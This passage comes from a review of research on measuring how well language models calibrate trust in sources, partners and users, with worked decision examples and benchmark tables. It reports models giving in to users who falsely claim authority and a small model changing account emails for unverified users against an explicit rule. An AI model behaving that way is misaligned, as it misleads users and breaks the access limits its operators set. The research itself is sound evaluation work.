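Such records could help with shared errors. Marchal and colleagues describe an agent that finds a fictional story on social media about a company's impending collapse and reports it as news. Other systems repeat the report, so readers seem to have several sources for the same claim. If each report carried its full history, a reader could see that all the reports came from one post and count them as one source. The formula for the effective number of sources can make the same correction only if the reader already knows how strongly the errors are correlated.

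A signature proves who sent a claim, but not that the claim is true. An agent's summary of its reasoning may also be a plausible story made up afterwards, which Marchal and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness of current models. If the third agent's training resembles that of the other two, it may share the mistake it is supposed to find. Developers could choose a third agent that is accurate and makes different errors from the other two, but they would first have to measure both qualities on the kind of question in dispute.

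Marchal and colleagues warn that records tracking authorship and identity at every step could also make surveillance easier. A source who needs anonymity, such as an employee reporting a crime, might then have to choose between staying safe and being believed.

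## How can well-placed trust be measured?

If experimenters set a source's reliability and the penalty for mistakes, they can calculate how much a model should rely on that source and compare this with how much it does. These values are rarely known for real texts, so the most exact tests use invented sources. For real texts, experimenters can count how often a model accepts correct ones and how often it accepts wrong ones.

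### Decisions with a known best answer

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner. The scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, such as following advice, delegating tasks and reviewing plans. The prompt gives the partner's chances of success, the price of each action and the feedback each action brings. The model makes three decisions in a row.

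In one scenario, the partner can do a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a final job of type X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. The partner succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. The model can delegate a job for free and see whether the partner succeeds, or pay for a backup, which guarantees that the job gets done but reveals nothing about the partner.

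| Job | Loss if the partner fails | Price of the backup |
|---|---|---|
| First (X) | 4 | 1.8 |
| Second (Y) | 8 | 2.6 |
| Third (X) | 12 | 3.5 |

After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's ability at X, leaving it good or weak with equal probability.

At the start, the partner succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Delegating the first job therefore costs 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 on average, which is already less than the backup. It also helps with the third job:

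1. If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to 87.5%, and the possible software change brings it down to 72.5%. Delegating the third job then costs 3.18 on average, less than the backup at 3.5.
2. If the first job fails, the chance falls to 25% and ends at 35% after the possible change. Delegating the third job would cost 5.88, so the model should buy the backup.
3. The Y job reveals nothing about X. Delegating it costs 2.24 on average, less than the backup at 2.6.

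Delegating first therefore costs 6.63 (1.12 + 2.24 + 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5). Buying the backup first costs 7.54 (1.8 + 2.24 + 3.5), because without feedback the backup is also the better choice for the third job. About a quarter of the difference (0.23 of 0.91) comes from what the model learns about its partner.

Chu and Huang do the same calculation for every scenario, working backwards from the last decision:

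Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

V(h) = min Q(h, a) over all available actions a

Here h is everything the model has seen so far, c is the immediate cost of action a, and o is the feedback that may follow. Q is the expected total cost of taking action a now and choosing perfectly afterwards, and V is the cost of the best action. After the third decision, V is zero. The regret of an action is its avoidable cost:

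regret = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Buying the first backup has a regret of 7.54 − 6.63 = 0.91. To compare scenarios with different prices, the researchers divide each regret by the regret of the worst available action. With only two actions, any wrong choice then scores 100%, however small its regret.

| Model | Decisions correct | All three correct | Average regret (worst action = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
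| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made 10 mistakes in 972 decisions. DeepSeek's accuracy probably understates its judgement, because an answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as a mistake and ended the scenario. DeepSeek never reached 82 later decisions for this reason. Each unreadable answer can prevent at most two later decisions, so at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 mistakes were unreadable answers.

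A model can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In 36 further tests, each model saw two versions of a partner's history in separate conversations. In one test, the partner works under a basic contract, and the model picks the next contract after a quality check. The basic contract is best if the partner passes, and a more expensive performance contract is best if the partner fails. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a failure. Both were right to become more cautious after the failure, but they bought too much protection in both cases. A test that recorded only whether the models changed their choice would have scored both as correct.

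Poor estimates of the partner's reliability explain only some of the mistakes. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities. On matched decisions, GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes and made three new ones, while Haiku corrected six and made five new ones. Qwen improved most, from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but six of its eight corrected decisions had originally been invalid answers.

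### When is a check worth its price?

The most common mistake was paying for tests that cost more than they were expected to save. In 74 scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two sources before starting work. The test was not worth buying in 32 of them, but Sonnet bought it in 29 of those and Gemini in 26. Only Sol never did. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, but six of the seven models bought the test. This was a clear mistake but a small one, raising their expected total cost from 10.01 to 10.26.

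Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 had no expected benefit even before the fee. This can happen when a test changes what the model believes about a source without changing what it should do. *Value of Information* (2026) traces this idea to 1960s decision theory, where the value of information is how much it is expected to improve the final action.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works this out for an agent that can act on a stored fact, decline to act, or check first. If p is the chance that the fact is wrong, θ the loss from acting on a wrong fact and κ the cost of declining, a check saves

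min(θp, κ) − [π × min(θp⁺, κ) + (1 − π) × min(θp⁻, κ)]

where π is the chance that the check confirms the fact, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the chances that the fact is wrong after a confirmation and after a contradiction. The agent should check only if this saving exceeds the fee.

Suppose an agent has stored a supplier's bank details, and there is a 10% chance they are out of date. A check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and asking a person instead of paying carries a penalty of 1. The chance that the details are out of date is then 1.2% if the check confirms them and 50% if it contradicts them.

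| Loss from a wrong payment | Best action without a check | After a confirmation | After a contradiction | Saved by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Pay | Pay | Pay | 0 |
| 20 | Ask | Pay | Ask | 0.62 |
| 100 | Ask | Ask | Ask | 0 |

The check is useless when the possible loss is small, because the agent should pay whatever the check shows. It is also useless when the possible loss is very large, because even a 1.2% risk is too high and the agent should ask a person either way. A perfect check would still save 0.9 in the last row, so high stakes call for a better check.

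Models also missed information worth having. Haiku skipped 8 of the 42 worthwhile tests, and several models overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both costs slightly less at first (1.84 against 1.86) but shows only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14 of 15 scenarios of this type. Chu and Huang also tested versions of seven of these scenarios with an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought the audit every time. Counting a model's checks is therefore a poor way to measure how well it checks.

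*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same standard to the questions an agent asks people. It measures the value of a hidden fact by how much regret not knowing it could cause. It also includes control facts that don't change the best plan, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything.

Chu and Huang did not compare human partners with AI partners (the three-job scenario, for instance, mentions only "the partner"), but their method would suit that comparison. An experimenter could call the same partner a person in one run and a language model in another, while keeping every probability and price the same. The best action would also stay the same, so the experimenter could calculate the cost of any change in the model's choices. The test would still involve a partner whose odds the model knows, whereas a model that reads a web page has to estimate the odds from the page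 itself.

### Paying to check a teammate

Experimenters can charge a model for each check to measure its trust without computing the best decision. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had four agents play a series of escape games. Each agent knows the solution to one puzzle, and the team needs all four solutions for its password. The agents can see who has endorsed a solution but not the solution itself. In each round, an agent can wait, pay a coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or submit a password. A correct password frees everyone still in the game, and a wrong one eliminates the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

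Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined in advance when it would be right. Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Scripted partner always right | Scripted partner wrong in the first game only |
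|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models cut their checks by 58% to 85% when the scripted partner was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking and rarely submitted a password. When the partner sometimes failed, 44% of Gemini's agents survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. 99% of Gemini's losses came from rounds in which nobody acted.

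After an early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7% when it had no memory. Opus and Sonnet continued to spread theirs across the team. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at a partner that failed in the first two games, but only 24% at one whose two failures came four games apart.

This method measures how much a model trusts its team, but not whether the team deserves that trust, because Chen did not calculate the best number of checks. It also does not isolate trust in the scripted partner. Without memory, GPT-5.1 checked that partner so rarely that nearly all of the later drop in its checks must have come from checking copies of itself less. A version with other models and people as teammates could show whether models trust their own kind more readily. The samples were also small, with five runs for each model in the reliable condition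 and ten in each of the others.

### Allowing for the speaker's motives

A well-informed source can still mislead. A salesperson may know exactly how long a battery lasts but have a reason to exaggerate. People often allow for such motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people find research less credible when they learn that a private company paid for it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested models against a rational standard from psychology. It assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's interests against their own:

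joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. Suppose a recommendation would cost the listener 2 and earn the speaker 10. A speaker with λ = 0.5 gets a joint reward of 4 from it and has reason to recommend the product anyway. At λ = 0.9, the joint reward is −0.8, and the speaker should keep quiet. A rational listener works backwards from the recommendation and gives it less weight when the speaker cares little about the listener and earns a lot.

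In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the researchers varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker stood to earn. Four large models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the rational standard closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. Three reasoning models followed it less closely, with correlations from 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.72 for o3-mini.

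Wu and colleagues then used transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube, with the product names removed. For the three models tested, the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models could evidently reason about motives but seldom did so when the text was long and the prompt didn't mention them.

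The drop may exaggerate the problem. The standard used each model's own ratings of how trustworthy the channel was and how much it gained. Every segment was a paid promotion, so these ratings may have varied little, which would make a high correlation harder to reach. The models in this part of the study also date from 2024.

All the speakers in these tests were people, so the tests could not detect whether a model wrongly treats AI text as neutral because no person wrote it. A machine-written advertisement, for example, still serves the motives of whoever ordered it.

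### Crossing author, label and correctness

Testing whether a model trusts AI text too much requires varying who wrote a text, who the model thinks wrote it, and whether it is right. Published studies have independently varied two of these at a time. Nahar and colleagues varied the stated author and the soundness of the argument. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied who wrote relationship advice and who its human readers were told wrote it. Sun and colleagues did the same with medical answers.

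Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, independently varied a source's reliability and the accuracy of its claim. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then showed them a number attributed to one of 132 news sites. The number was either the true answer or a half, a third, double or triple the true answer. The models moved their answers about as far towards numbers from reliable sites as towards numbers from unreliable ones (a correlation of 0.03), and slightly further towards numbers from popular sites (0.07). Most were also poor at telling helpful numbers from harmful ones, though GPT-5 did best (0.22).

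The models had more information about the sites than they used. When asked to rate each site first, they gave ratings that correlated with the sites' actual reliability (0.41), and they then followed those ratings fairly well (0.46).

An experimenter could combine the existing controls in one test. It would start from the comparison suggested for persuasion, with human and AI arguments matched for content, length and quality, and shown with a true label, a false label or none. It would then add three controls:

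1. For every question, people and several models argue for the right answer and for one fixed wrong answer. Right and wrong texts then concern the same questions, so they are equally difficult.
2. The model reads each text in a new conversation and accepts or rejects its answer. Each label is true for half of the texts.
3. In a separate conversation, the model also answers the question without any text, because it will tend to accept whatever it already believes.

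The AI texts should include some by the model under test and some by other models, so that an experimenter can distinguish a model's preference for its own text from trust in AI text generally. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked unattributed wrong answers to questions about medical images, and every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. This held after the researchers allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's wrong answers were.

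Style is harder to match because if a model rewrites all the texts in one style, the human texts become partly machine-written, and any preference for AI prose disappears from the results. The test therefore needs two versions, one with the original wording and one with matched style. The difference between their results would show how much the wording contributes to trust.

### Discernment and leniency

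Acceptance rates mix two things, how well a model tells right from wrong and how readily it accepts anything. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates them. It treats each text as producing some degree of conviction, which is higher on average for correct texts, and assumes that the model accepts a text when its conviction passes a threshold. If H is the share of correct texts that the model accepts and F the share of wrong ones, then

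sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell right from wrong. A negative c means that it accepts texts readily, and a positive c that it is reluctant.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used these formulas to study models whose users disagreed with them. Two GPT-6 models had a sensitivity of 1.5 to 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. When users cited a textbook the model could not look up, five of the seven models became more willing to give in, and four of them became worse at telling valid corrections from false ones. More forceful wording had little effect.

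The researchers also told three models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when reconsidered. When users claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B then gave in to users who were wrong 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. Most of the change was in the threshold for changing an answer, which a count of successful manipulations would have missed.

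Now suppose that a model takes the crossed test and gives these invented results for correctly labelled texts:

| | AI texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct texts accepted (H) | 90% | 74% |
| Wrong texts accepted (F) | 50% | 26% |
| H − F | 40 points | 48 points |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.29 |
| Threshold c | −0.64 | 0 |

The model distinguishes correct from incorrect text equally well whether a human or an AI wrote it, but it applies a laxer standard when accepting AI text. Comparing acceptance rates alone would have suggested that it was worse at judging AI text.

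Swapping the labels shows whether the wording or the label causes the laxer standard. If the wording is the cause, the threshold will still be −0.64 for AI texts labelled as human-written; if the label is the cause, it will be −0.64 for human texts labelled as AI-written.

| True author | Label | Threshold if the wording matters | Threshold if the label matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | −0.64 | −0.64 |
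| AI | Human | −0.64 | 0 |
| Human | AI | 0 | −0.64 |
| Human | Human | 0 | 0 |

A laxer standard is not always a mistake. The best threshold depends on how many texts are wrong and on the cost of each kind of error:

best c = (1/d′) × ln [(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong text) / (share correct × cost of rejecting a correct one)]

If both errors are equally bad, −0.64 is the best threshold when about 69% of the texts are correct. It is a reasonable threshold for a model that treats each AI text as about 69% likely to be correct, even though only half of the texts in the test are. So the experimenter should tell the model that half of the texts of each kind are wrong. If the gap remains, the model accepts AI text too readily, at least in this test.

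The test would also need many texts. With 150 correct and 150 wrong texts of each kind, the margin of error would be about ±0.23 for the gap in thresholds and ±0.46 for the gap in sensitivity. That would be enough to detect a threshold gap of 0.64, but the test could still miss a noticeable difference in how well the model judges the two kinds of text. The formulas also assume that conviction varies equally for correct and wrong texts, which Basta and colleagues did not test in their own data. The experimenter could check this by asking the model for a confidence rating as well as a verdict.

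### Gaps in the crossed test

A model may behave differently when it reads several texts at once than when it reads one. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably criticised a claim with bad statistics when they saw it alone, though they criticised sound claims too. When the same claim appeared among four sources, the models picked its source as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time. They picked that source only 7% to 36% of the time when the claim had no statistics, so the invented figures made the source more convincing. A search assistant usually reads several pages at once, so the crossed test could make it look more careful than it is.

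Accepting a claim is also different from acting on it. Basta and colleagues tested the same seven models as customer-support agents, with a rule that they could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Llama 3.3 70B, which gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure, never broke the rule in 960 conversations with unverified users. Ministral 3 3B broke it in 36% of conversations where an unverified user claimed authority. The rule was explicit and the system reported whether the user had passed, so the task took much less judgement than deciding whether a text is true. Still, a model's score for accepting claims would have poorly predicted which agent was safe.

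The crossed test also leaves out experience with a source, because each text arrives in a new conversation from one with no track record. It doesn't cover texts without a right answer, such as a product description or a short story, so experimenters still need human readers as the baseline for those.
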